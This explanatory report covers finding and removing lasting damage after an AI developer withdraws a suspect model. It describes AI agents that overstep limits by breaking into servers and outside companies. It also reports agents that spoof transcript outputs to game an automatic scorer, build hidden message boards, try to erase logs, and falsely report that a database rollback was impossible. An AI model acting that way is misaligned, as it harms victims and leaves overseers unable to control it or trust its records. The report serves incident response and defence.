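# Damage that remains after an AI developer falls back to weaker models: finding it and cleaning it up

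## What a downgrade stops and what it leaves in place

In an emergency downgrade, an AI developer stops using a strong model and carries on with weaker ones, usually under closer human approval. This happens when the developer discovers that the strong model has been working against it, for example by taking passwords it wasn't authorized to use or sabotaging an experiment. The downgrade stops the model from doing anything more, but whatever it did earlier stays in the company's code, servers, research findings and training data until someone finds and removes it. The clean-up is similar to the one after a dishonest employee is dismissed, except that by 2026 the model may have written most of the company's software.

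### What the switch changes

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Saved weights do nothing until a developer loads them onto computers and runs them. When the developer also connects them to software that lets the model read files, run commands and call other programs over many steps to pursue a goal, the combination is called an agent. One set of weights can power thousands of agents at once. What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which are the rights the developer has given to the accounts and credentials (passwords, keys, digital tokens) it uses.

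In an emergency downgrade, the developer replaces one set of model weights with an older set. It usually also cuts permissions, so a person must approve steps that agents used to take alone. The suspect model is the withdrawn one, whose past actions are in doubt, and the fallback model is its weaker replacement. The suspect period runs from the suspect model's first possible harmful action to its full withdrawal.

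Fully withdrawing a model can take longer than it first appears. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had reported by 23 July that every job using the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July the company shut down one more checkpoint of that family, which had been running with little traffic. A suspect period based on these dates should therefore end on 29 July. OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the model at issue.

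Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, addresses how far to downgrade in its essay *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. If a company catches a production model seriously trying to escape or to sabotage research, the essay recommends disclosing this publicly and halting virtually all use of models of similar or greater capability.

A downgrade does not reverse what the agents have already done. Running a model does not normally change its weights, so the weights file that the developer locks away holds no record of the agents' actions, and deleting it would repair nothing. Whether the developer can undo the effects depends largely on how it prepared. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Vanlightly points out that some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that has since been read, while others can be undone only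 if logs, older versions or read-only backups existed before the agent acted.

### How damage outlasts the model

Persisting damage is any harmful effect of the suspect model's actions that continues after the developer withdraws the model. It can last in three ways, and each needs a different kind of cleanup.

Some damage keeps working when no model is running. For example, if an agent has created an administrator's account, the account still accepts its password after the agent is shut down. Security staff call this a foothold, meaning an account, credential, program or setting that lets an intruder return. OpenAI found a foothold in early July 2026 on Artifactory, the server its agents fetched software packages from. An agent had created a lasting user account there, and agents had installed plug-ins that let them run commands.

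A foothold can also pass from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the Artifactory store, and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had by then withdrawn only the model behind the earlier activity, the keys would still have been available to other models.

Other damage has no effect until a trigger appears or another user encounters it. A backdoor is a hidden feature in software or a model that gives access or changes behaviour when its trigger appears. For example, a login program might admit anyone who types a certain phrase. In a case described in OpenAI's report, an agent replaced a trusted container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) with one it controlled. The next job to request the trusted image could have run the substitute without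 its user knowing, though OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. Because such damage produces no symptoms until it is activated, a month without problems after a downgrade is weak evidence that the systems are clean.

Damage is hardest to clean up once it has become part of something else. Suppose the suspect model wrote training examples, some designed to give a later model a hidden loyalty, and the developer has begun training a new model on them. This is data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that a model trained on them behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The new model is a successor model, one trained wholly or partly on data, code or feedback that the suspect model produced. Deleting the examples now would not remove their effect from the successor's weights.

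Damage can also remain in decisions. If managers cancel a backup tool because a falsified study reported that a monitoring tool catches nearly every attack, retracting the study later won't restore the backup unless someone remembers why it was cancelled.

Restoring everything to the day before the suspect period began is right for some systems, provided that a known-good copy exists, meaning a version saved before the period and protected from change since. Doing this to a whole company would be drastic, because most of what the suspect model did was probably honest work, and some of it was repair. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how far the developer of the Claude models has automated its own research, reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. A blanket restoration covering that month would bring the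 errors back. It also wouldn't reverse the managers' decision about the backup tool, because restoring old files doesn't undo a decision people have made.

### How much work comes into question

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which reports on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at more than 90% in September 2026. "Contributions" and "merged code" may not be counted the same way, so comparing the two figures is a poor way to judge how fast the share is growing. Even a search limited to code the model wrote would cover the great majority of recent code.

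According to the same filing, Anthropic uses Claude not only for code but also to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate safety audits, so one model contributes to each of the places where damage could remain. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

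People's capacity to review agents' work has not kept up with its volume. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in Financial Express, reports from the same study that the ratio in the research organisations was 19 to one. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

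Automated monitors fill part of the gap. One screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. Another reviews the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. A developer trying to reconstruct three months of such activity would find that people had looked at almost none of it when it happened.

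These are one company's reports about itself, and they measure exposure, which is not evidence that Claude has damaged anything. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that counting them almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But quantity is the relevant measure for a clean-up, because someone has to examine the useless lines as well as the useful ones.

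### The missing searcher

The downgrade takes away the most capable AI model, which would have been the obvious tool for going through so much material. The central difficulty of the clean-up is that a weaker fallback model must look for flaws that a stronger model may have introduced on purpose and taken care to hide.

How much ability a developer loses depends on how far back it falls. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On that measure, a developer who fell back by half a year would go from succeeding on about three in four tasks to about one in four. This comparison is rough because a Claude model judged the successes and the mix of tasks can shift from month to month. The tasks were also ordinary engineering that nobody had deliberately made misleading, so a fallback model looking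 for deliberate sabotage might well do worse.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. If a suspect model has been doing these reviews, its approvals are in doubt along with its code. A change that it both wrote and approved has had no independent check unless a person read it too.

Developers cannot rely on the suspect model's account of where the damage is, though asking for one would be quick. Agents can misreport the harm they have done even when they show no sign of malice. Vanlightly recalls an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes, then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered the data.

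A weaker searcher has some advantages. It can spend weeks searching, while the suspect model may have had only minutes to act. It can compare a system with older copies of it and go through logs that the suspect model could not edit, if there are any. The suspect model also had to act without information about which of its traces anyone would later examine. Whether these advantages make up for the searcher's lower ability probably depends on the material. A list of accounts, for example, is much easier to check against a record than a subtle statistical choice in a research paper.

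### Observed damage and experimental damage

Developers have seen two kinds of lasting damage in practice: footholds in infrastructure, as at OpenAI, and weakened monitoring, where an agent loosens the checks on its own work. Research sabotage, or deliberately making a study reach a wrong main result, is so far known only from experiments in which researchers planted the flaws themselves and measured whether auditors could find them. Deliberate poisoning of a successor model is also known only from experiments.

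Noisy damage is more likely to be noticed, so this division does not show which kind is more common. OpenAI's responders discovered the unauthorised Artifactory account after the agents' heavy traffic had taken the server down. A falsified research result causes no such disruption and looks like an honest error or a real finding, so a company could hold several without knowing.

According to OpenAI, the July agents were trying to solve their test problems, and the break-ins were a by-product. A stolen key is obviously useful to agents with that aim, but they would have no obvious reason to corrupt a safety study. The incident therefore shows that lasting damage can arise without any hostility towards the developer, but it is little evidence that the same models would have sabotaged research.

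According to the report, agents began leaving notes for one another on the Artifactory server in May, using it as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. The company restricted what they could do there in early July, but on 8 July agents found a new way to pass notes through the same server. OpenAI says the model had been trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open, so it may have learned the habit in training and kept it after the restrictions. The timing suggests this but doesn't establish it, and nobody had planted the habit as they would in an experiment. Still, damage absorbed in training would look like this from outside, because the disposition to build a channel would remain in the weights after the developer closed the existing one.

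### An invented laboratory

No developer has published a full inventory of what a suspect model touched, so the calculations below use an invented laboratory with round numbers. Its staff caught their strongest model in one clear act of sabotage and made an emergency downgrade. They do not know what else the model did. The suspect period is 90 days.

| What the suspect model produced or could reach | Quantity | How damage there would mainly persist |
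|---|---|---|
| Merged code changes | 40,000 | Waiting for a trigger or a user |
| Research results | 120 | Absorbed into decisions and later studies |
| Credentials within its reach | 5,000 | Working on, in whoever's hands |
| Documents it wrote for a training set | 10 million | Absorbed into any model trained on them |
| Successor models in training on that set | 1 | Already in the weights, to an unknown degree |

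Reading everything is hardly practical. At half an hour each, reading the 40,000 code changes would take 20,000 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for 50 engineers. At one minute per document, reading the training set would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year.

Reading a random sample takes less time but finds little. Suppose that four of the 40,000 changes are harmful and that the engineers read 1,000 chosen at random. Each harmful change has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.975⁴, or just under 10%. The chance that it includes all four is roughly four in ten million. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that an engineer who reads a harmful change will recognise it.

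The laboratory can replace all 5,000 credentials without learning which ones the model copied. But it would lose three months of work if it threw out all 40,000 code changes, so it has to search those for damage.

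## Establishing when the damage began and what the models did

The example of the invented laboratory assumed a suspect period of 90 days. A real developer has to work out the period under pressure, from records it kept for other purposes. That period determines which backup is old enough to serve as a known-good copy, and how much code, data and research someone will have to search.

### The order of the first steps

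The first step is to stop the workloads, because agents that are still running keep changing the evidence. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the test run behind it at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, broke out of their container onto the machine beneath it and created a new administrator account. At 17:11, containers and storage volumes that the agents had set up in the company's cloud were also deleted. OpenAI does not say whether agents or staff did this. An investigator would want to know, because deletion by the agents, unlike deletion by staff, would suggest an attempt to hide something.

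Staff should copy a system's storage and logs before anyone cleans it. OpenAI did so on 5 July, when it took the compromised package server offline and preserved its storage before putting a rebuilt server into service early the next day. OpenAI attributes the earliest events in its timeline to the old server, so a simple wipe would probably have erased the evidence of them. On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files saved from an outside storage account where agents had been keeping stolen material. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. This was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

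Staff should keep the copies somewhere that none of the suspect model's accounts can write to. They should also record a hash of each copy, a short value computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. Most logging systems delete old entries automatically, and someone has to switch that off on the first day, or the earliest entries will keep disappearing during the investigation.

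With the evidence safe, the developer can set a provisional start for the suspect period and list every place where the model could have left a lasting mark, whatever the access rules were meant to allow. A list of permissions can miss some of these places. Even after OpenAI restricted what its agents could do on the package server, they wrote messages to one another there as folder names. Other OpenAI agents were meant to be able to read the internet but not write to it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), they found they could edit DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, and researchers attributed roughly 17,000 edits to them. A useful list also covers places the model reached with other people's credentials. For OpenAI, these included a container that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and no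 internal list would have included that container.

The last step is to reconstruct the sequence of the models' actions. This often uncovers an earlier event than anyone expected, and investigators then have to set an earlier start date and review the list of systems again.

### Ninety days from the first file to the discovery

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to follow the July incident from its start. ExploitGym, which appears in the table, tests whether a model can exploit software flaws.

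| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the package server, the first known case | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Left a note on the server asking for a missing file; other agents found such notes and began to use them as a message board | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
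| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and created two accounts | No response reported |
| 27 June | Probed machines on the research network | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run; they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, preserved the storage and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | No response reported; tests had resumed the day before |
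| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No response reported |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Regained administrator access and spread through OpenAI's research cloud | An alert led to the shutdown of the run |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

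The first file came 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A search that began with the intrusion at Hugging Face on 11 July would miss the first 82 of those days. During that time, the first administrator accounts and the plug-ins on the package server appeared, and agents in training runs were already working around their restrictions.

They also include activity on Hugging Face's own platform. On 13 May an agent used somebody's publicly exposed access token to look for a file there, and on 26 May agents used several more tokens to create a repository and set up small relay programs. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, so an investigation of the break-in could reasonably leave it out, but a search for remaining damage would have to check whether the relay programs were still running.

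Published accounts give different start dates. OpenAI's summary starts with the escape on 8 July. Fortune (2026) dates the activities leading up to the breach to May, based on what OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference. Outside investigators examined a period starting on 26 June, which OpenAI chose because agents first gained administrator rights that day. 20 April appears only in the table at the end of OpenAI's report, and the main text begins on 8 May.

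The earliest date is the safest starting point for a clean-up, but the evidence that any harm began on 20 April is weak. OpenAI calls it the earliest confirmed write of 2026 on that server and does not say which model was responsible or what the file was for. The first write with a clear purpose came on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to trick the package server into fetching online documents that it needed for a spreadsheet task but could not open. The attempt failed but left a file behind. A developer in this position might treat 8 May as the first known attempt to get round a restriction and still start its search on 20 April, since searching the extra 18 days adds little work. The 8 May attempt happened during training, so a suspect period can begin before the suspect model is finished.

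The delay happened despite earlier warnings. On 27 June responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When the server failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The first steps in an investigation therefore include rereading closed alerts and old support tickets, and asking staff whether they noticed anything odd that they didn't pursue.

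OpenAI says the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the early July incident closely, and it does not show that the same monitoring would have caught the quieter activity in April or May.

### Delays in other incidents

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack much faster than OpenAI did. The agents first obtained confidential data from its servers early on 11 July, and the last action it recovered dates from the afternoon of 13 July, less than two and a half days later. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals identified several of them as related. Detection was easier for Hugging Face in one respect, because nobody was supposed to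 be running commands on those machines, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents whose assigned task was to attack software.

That speed is not typical. In June, OpenAI agents entered Australian public health websites and read public and non-public files. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays Financial Times reporting, Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI first emailed a public address on 10 September, and that the email took another five days to reach the country's cyber security department. Even if the agents acted on the last day of June, 72 days passed before OpenAI sent the email and 77 before it reached the people who could investigate.

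The agents began posting on DSEWiki in May. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and that the agents responded by making backup pages. After the activity stopped, OpenAI employees visited the site. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers took these visits as a sign that the company had probably learned of the posts and shut the agents down, though it apparently chose not to disclose the episode. If they are right, most of the delay before the public heard of it came after OpenAI found out.

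The moderator's deletions were sensible, but they also removed evidence. At least one of the deleted pages, an agent's 21 June request for Australian prescription data, survives because somebody had saved a copy. People anywhere can destroy evidence when they clean up without knowing what they are looking at. An engineer who sees a strange account on a test server, for example, may well just remove it.

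Delay also affects some evidence more than other evidence, because different organisations hold it. Zainab Ali Majid, a co-founder of the forensics firm Asymmetric Security, points out that OpenAI holds most of the records of its agents' reasoning, while the victims hold some records of what the agents downloaded. In Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, she warns that the gap between the attacks and OpenAI's notifications could hamper a full investigation. A victim that keeps its logs for 30 days and learns of an intrusion after 72 days has usually lost its own records of what happened.

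### Rebuilding the sequence of actions

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. This depended on luck, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier shows in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which quotes the company's summary of its method. The agents had taken over a sandbox on the internet (an isolated environment for running code) and directed the whole attack from there. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while fighting off the intrusion.

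Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their commands into pieces and encrypted them. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with help from an AI model running on its own computers. Analysts then worked out which commands each log entry stood for and which entries were answers the agents had submitted to their test. They compared these with Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets, its public API and the containers involved. They sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, with an average of just under three actions each.

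Comparing the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own logs makes the reconstruction credible. The agents' logs record what they tried, and the platform's logs record what happened as a result. An action that appears in both is well supported. One that appears only in the agents' logs may have failed, and one that appears only in the platform's logs means that part of the agents' record is missing. The disclosure of 16 July mentions another reason to compare them: some of the activity was a decoy, and the analysts had to separate it from the actions that did real damage.

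Counting actions by day gives a rough idea of which days to examine most closely. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July, when the agents moved from single machines into the company's wider network. The 1,130 actions on 13 July included persistence and cleanup, so that day may matter more than 11 July to someone looking for what the agents left behind.

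A developer investigating its own models normally has transcripts, which Hugging Face lacked. Each transcript records the commands one agent issued (its tool calls), the output that came back, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote out along the way. EDRM's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* separates this private reasoning from the messages that agents left for one another, because only the messages are communication. Both the reasoning and the messages can show how an incident developed.

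Reading the agents' reasoning can change the conclusion about their motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The motive matters to a clean-up because an agent that wants answers has reason to touch datasets, while one that wants to fool a scorer also has reason to tamper with scorers, logs and test programs.

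Their investigation also shows how the choice of transcripts affects what investigators find. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the known intrusion steps. Such a search is good at finding agents that took those steps but can easily miss anything else. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. The investigators say that the additional data and time on site led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

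They checked the larger collection with a method any developer could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the collection held only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Even if every message in a sample of 100 can be traced, as many as 3% of all the messages could still be untraceable, at 95% confidence.

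The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the missing times and tested their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. A developer that records the time of each action as it happens avoids this work and can match an agent's commands to server logs to the second.

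### Records that agents could alter

METR and Redwood Research found that some of the transcripts were false. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. One transcript shows a harmless command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained clear evidence of such substitutions.

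All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents said they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. The investigators saw no agent say that it wanted to deceive people. An agent had to set up the technique before using it, and the set-up is visible in the transcript. An investigator can look for that step and treat the tool calls after it as unconfirmed until another record supports them.

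Still, the 7% figure is probably too low, because the AI model that Wijk and colleagues used to search for falsified calls missed some, including those of the agent that founded the message board. The researchers expected falsification on a larger scale to include at least a few half-concealed attempts, and they found none. But they could not rule it out, because a successful falsification leaves little evidence.

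OpenAI's account is more reassuring. OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote a log afterwards. An intact log can still contain a false answer if the answer was false when the machine gave it. Wijk and colleagues likewise found no case of an agent successfully editing its transcript afterwards. But they did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so this explanation is a guess. A clean-up should plan for the worse case, because the investigators describe particular falsified calls and OpenAI's assurance covers only the attempts it noticed.

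Other gaps came from container resets. A reset erased the most recent part of an agent's transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its posted messages on the board. Some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose for this reason. The investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, though a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence.

The date of a copy matters because agents may have altered the original before it was made. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the messages much, but could not rule it out. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which raises a similar doubt about the sensors' records. OpenAI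 does not report that agents used these credentials, but an investigator would still want a second source for anything the sensors recorded after agents read them.

Even fewer traces were available outside OpenAI. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes Asymmetric Security's 48-hour investigation, using only public data, into reported activity by OpenAI agents against the Australian government and other organisations. The team found that the agents had accessed staging environments, where organisations test websites before release. Some of the methods the agents used to reach the web had left records erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data from public information alone.

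One such method was to open temporary mailboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malicious software. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm could not establish whether the agents meant to hide or were only working around the limits of a test. OpenAI replied that most of the activity was routine research. A private account hides its contents from outsiders whatever the agent intended, but intent affects how much to trust the remaining records, because an agent that wanted to hide would have had reason to alter those too.

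Nobody has examined the whole period with access to all the records, and the existing accounts only partly overlap. The dates for Asymmetric Security's work come from Smalley (2026), *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

| Account | Period | Records used | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 April to 29 July | Its own servers, alerts and transcripts; files from the outside storage account | Its handling of alignment incidents in training, which it is reviewing separately |
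| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Some of the agents' logs; its own platform logs | The agents' reasoning; events inside OpenAI |
| Wijk and colleagues | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all transcripts from 7 July on | About 1,300 transcripts; a copy of the main message board | Earlier incidents in training; the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems; the extent of the security damage |
| Ali Majid and colleagues | March to 20 September | Public data | The agents' reasoning; the victims' private logs |

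OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation and could redact non-public information from the result, though the investigators received no compensation from it except free use of its models. OpenAI is the only source for the later intrusion into its research cloud, where a developer would most expect lasting damage, though the security firm CrowdStrike was engaged to validate key findings.

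### A short or a long suspect period

Suppose the invented laboratory's model first used tools 90 days before the withdrawal, while still in training, and committed its one known act of sabotage 14 days before the withdrawal. The staff could start the suspect period on either date.

If the model worked at a steady rate, the last 14 days hold only about 6,200 of the 40,000 code changes. Fifty engineers could read those in eight working days, compared with ten weeks for all 40,000. But if the four harmful changes fell at random over the 90 days, the chance that none of them is in the last 14 is (76/90)⁴, or 51%, and the chance that all four are is about one in 1,700. The harmful changes could be more concentrated in the last 14 days, for instance if the model gained most of its permissions near the end, but the laboratory would need records to know that.

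Setting the start date too late also makes the backups unreliable. If the suspect period covers only the 14 days before the withdrawal, a copy of the code from day 15 would count as known-good, even though the model had already been working for more than ten weeks. Restoring that copy would bring back any earlier damage, and people would assume the code was clean. Setting the date too early mainly wastes money and discards honest work.

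So the laboratory should assume the longer period by default and search the most suspect material first. It can use the 90-day date at once for choosing backups and replacing credentials, where the drawbacks of going back further are small. Its engineers can start with the last 14 days and the systems the sabotage affected, then work backwards, treating everything they have not yet checked as suspect. They can shorten the period for a particular system if records the model could not alter show that it could not write to that system before a certain date.

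That choice exists only if the logs go back far enough. They have to cover the time from the first harmful action to its discovery, the time staff then need to switch off automatic deletion, and an earlier period of normal activity for comparison. For the laboratory, these might be 90, 7 and 30 days, or 127 in total. If it kept logs for only 30 days and took a week to stop the deletion, it would have records for only the last 23 of the 90 days. Keeping everything for 127 days is expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of "petabytes of agent activity logs" in his company's review, according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*. A laboratory that cannot afford to keep full transcripts that long could still keep smaller records, such as logins, permission changes, and which account wrote which file and when.

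## Choosing who searches for the damage

Once the developer has secured its records and set a provisional suspect period, it has to choose who will search the material for damage. The candidates are human experts, the fallback model, a model from outside the company, and the suspect model, running on sealed-off machines. Each has a serious weakness, so a developer will probably want to use at least two.

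### The candidates

An outside model can be another developer's model, which runs on that developer's computers, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The table lists the two separately because they differ so much in confidentiality.

| Searcher | Skill | Speed | Trustworthiness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | High, each in a narrow area | Very low | High, unless they approved the work in question | Good for staff; outsiders need access to secrets |
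| Fallback model | Below the suspect model's | High | Fairly high, unless it learned from the suspect model's output | Good |
| Another developer's hosted model | May match the suspect model's | High, if the provider allows the work | Independent of the suspect model | Poor, since the material goes to another company |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Usually below the best hosted models | High, with enough hardware | Independent, but needs vetting | Good |
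| Suspect model, sealed off | Highest | High | Lowest | Good while the seal holds |

Careful human checking is slower than most plans allow for. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired people, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, to mark 200 proofs that AI models had written for recent olympiad problems. Marking and reviewing took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per proof. If code changes took as long to check as these proofs, the invented laboratory's 50 engineers would need 50 weeks rather than ten to check all 40,000 changes.

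The suspect model would not remember what it did, but it might still recognise its own habits and guess where it would have hidden something. OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model that drove most of the July attack, and had restricted research access to it. That precaution also meant nobody could question the model or test how it behaved.

A developer that wants to use its suspect model has to isolate it physically. The July agents started in an environment OpenAI had considered highly isolated, and they got out through the package server. It would be safer to run the model on a machine with no network connection that holds copies of the files but no working credentials, and to have a person take only text off the machine.

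### Whether a weaker model can find a stronger model's flaws

One argument for using the weaker searcher is that the suspect model can no longer see which files have been opened and change the others. The searcher can therefore read one file fifty times with different questions, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. With full access, it can also run the code. Checking is also often easier than producing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prime factors, which are hard to find for a large number but easy to check by multiplying them.

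Prime factors are a favourable example because a correct answer can be checked directly. A code change with a hidden flaw can't be checked this way, and its author may have known what the searcher tends to overlook. For instance, if the fallback model previously reviewed the company's code, the suspect model could have learned from those reviews which flaws the fallback model misses.

Experiments from 2025 show how much a checker's ability matters when nobody is hiding anything. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to mark the steps of the same 200 proofs, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The two averages in the paper imply that GPT-5 caught about 79% of the wrong steps and its smaller version, GPT-5-Mini, caught 67%. By the same calculation, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B caught 57%, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% and GPT-4.1 caught only 14%. All five accepted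 more than 90% of the correct steps, so the weak checkers failed mainly by passing almost everything.

The result for gpt-oss-20B is encouraging for a developer with a modest fallback model. The model caught four times as many errors as GPT-4.1, probably because it reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.1 does not. But these proofs were relatively easy for a weak model to check. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and got the smallest share of them right, so many of the errors came from the weakest of the three models that wrote the proofs. Errors were also common, at 42% of all steps, whereas the laboratory is looking for perhaps four harmful changes in 40,000.

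Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both authors and checkers on about 4,400 problems with known answers. A given checker caught a smaller share of the author's errors when the author was stronger. This is the clearest evidence against relying on a weaker searcher, although the models were small or old by 2026 standards.

A somewhat stronger fallback model may not help much either. Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the relationship was steady only for problems of medium difficulty. In some cases, especially when a strong model had written the answers, GPT-4o improved the results no more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. On harder problems, checkers rejected more correct answers but did not consistently miss more errors. If the same holds for code, checkers will raise many false alarms about difficult parts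 of a system. Those false alarms take time to investigate but do not leave damage in place.

Zhou and colleagues also cite a parallel study that found checkers from a different model family particularly effective. An outside model may therefore be worth adding even if it is no stronger than the fallback model. The suspect model is also less likely to have learned the outside model's weaknesses.

The instructions matter as well as the choice of model. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people and models could spot flaws in written reasoning. Both had the most trouble with omissions, where a necessary premise is missing. A missing safety check in a program is a similar flaw. With a general instruction to look for errors, models caught 31% of omissions. With a list of error types, they caught 79%, and the false alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. An instruction aimed at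 omissions raised the detection rate to 90% but produced false alarms on half the sound examples.

Those rates would give the following results for the laboratory's 40,000 code changes, four of them harmful. The rates come from short pieces of reasoning, so the percentages for code would probably differ, but the trade-off is likely to be similar.

| Instruction to the searcher | Harmful changes caught, on average | Chance of catching all four | Honest changes flagged | Time for 50 engineers to review the flags |
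|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors | 1.2 | 1% | 8,000 | 2 weeks |
| Look for each type on a list | 3.2 | 39% | 8,000 | 2 weeks |
| Look for omissions | 3.6 | 66% | 20,000 | 5 weeks |

A weaker model with good instructions can plausibly find most of the damage that a stronger model left through carelessness, and find it much faster than people could. None of these experiments tested errors that their author had hidden after studying the model that would search for them, so they give little reason to expect the same success with errors hidden that way.

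### Why a finding is worth more than a clean report

A developer can use findings from a searcher it does not trust at all, including the suspect model, if an engineer can check them. Suppose the searcher reports that a login program accepts a password it should reject. An engineer can try the password on a copy of the program. If the program accepts it, the flaw is real, regardless of who reported it or why.

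If a searcher reports that 500 files contain no flaws, the engineer has no specific finding to test and can check the report independently only by having the files searched again. The report would look the same whether the searcher examined every file properly, stopped after 40, or found a flaw and kept quiet.

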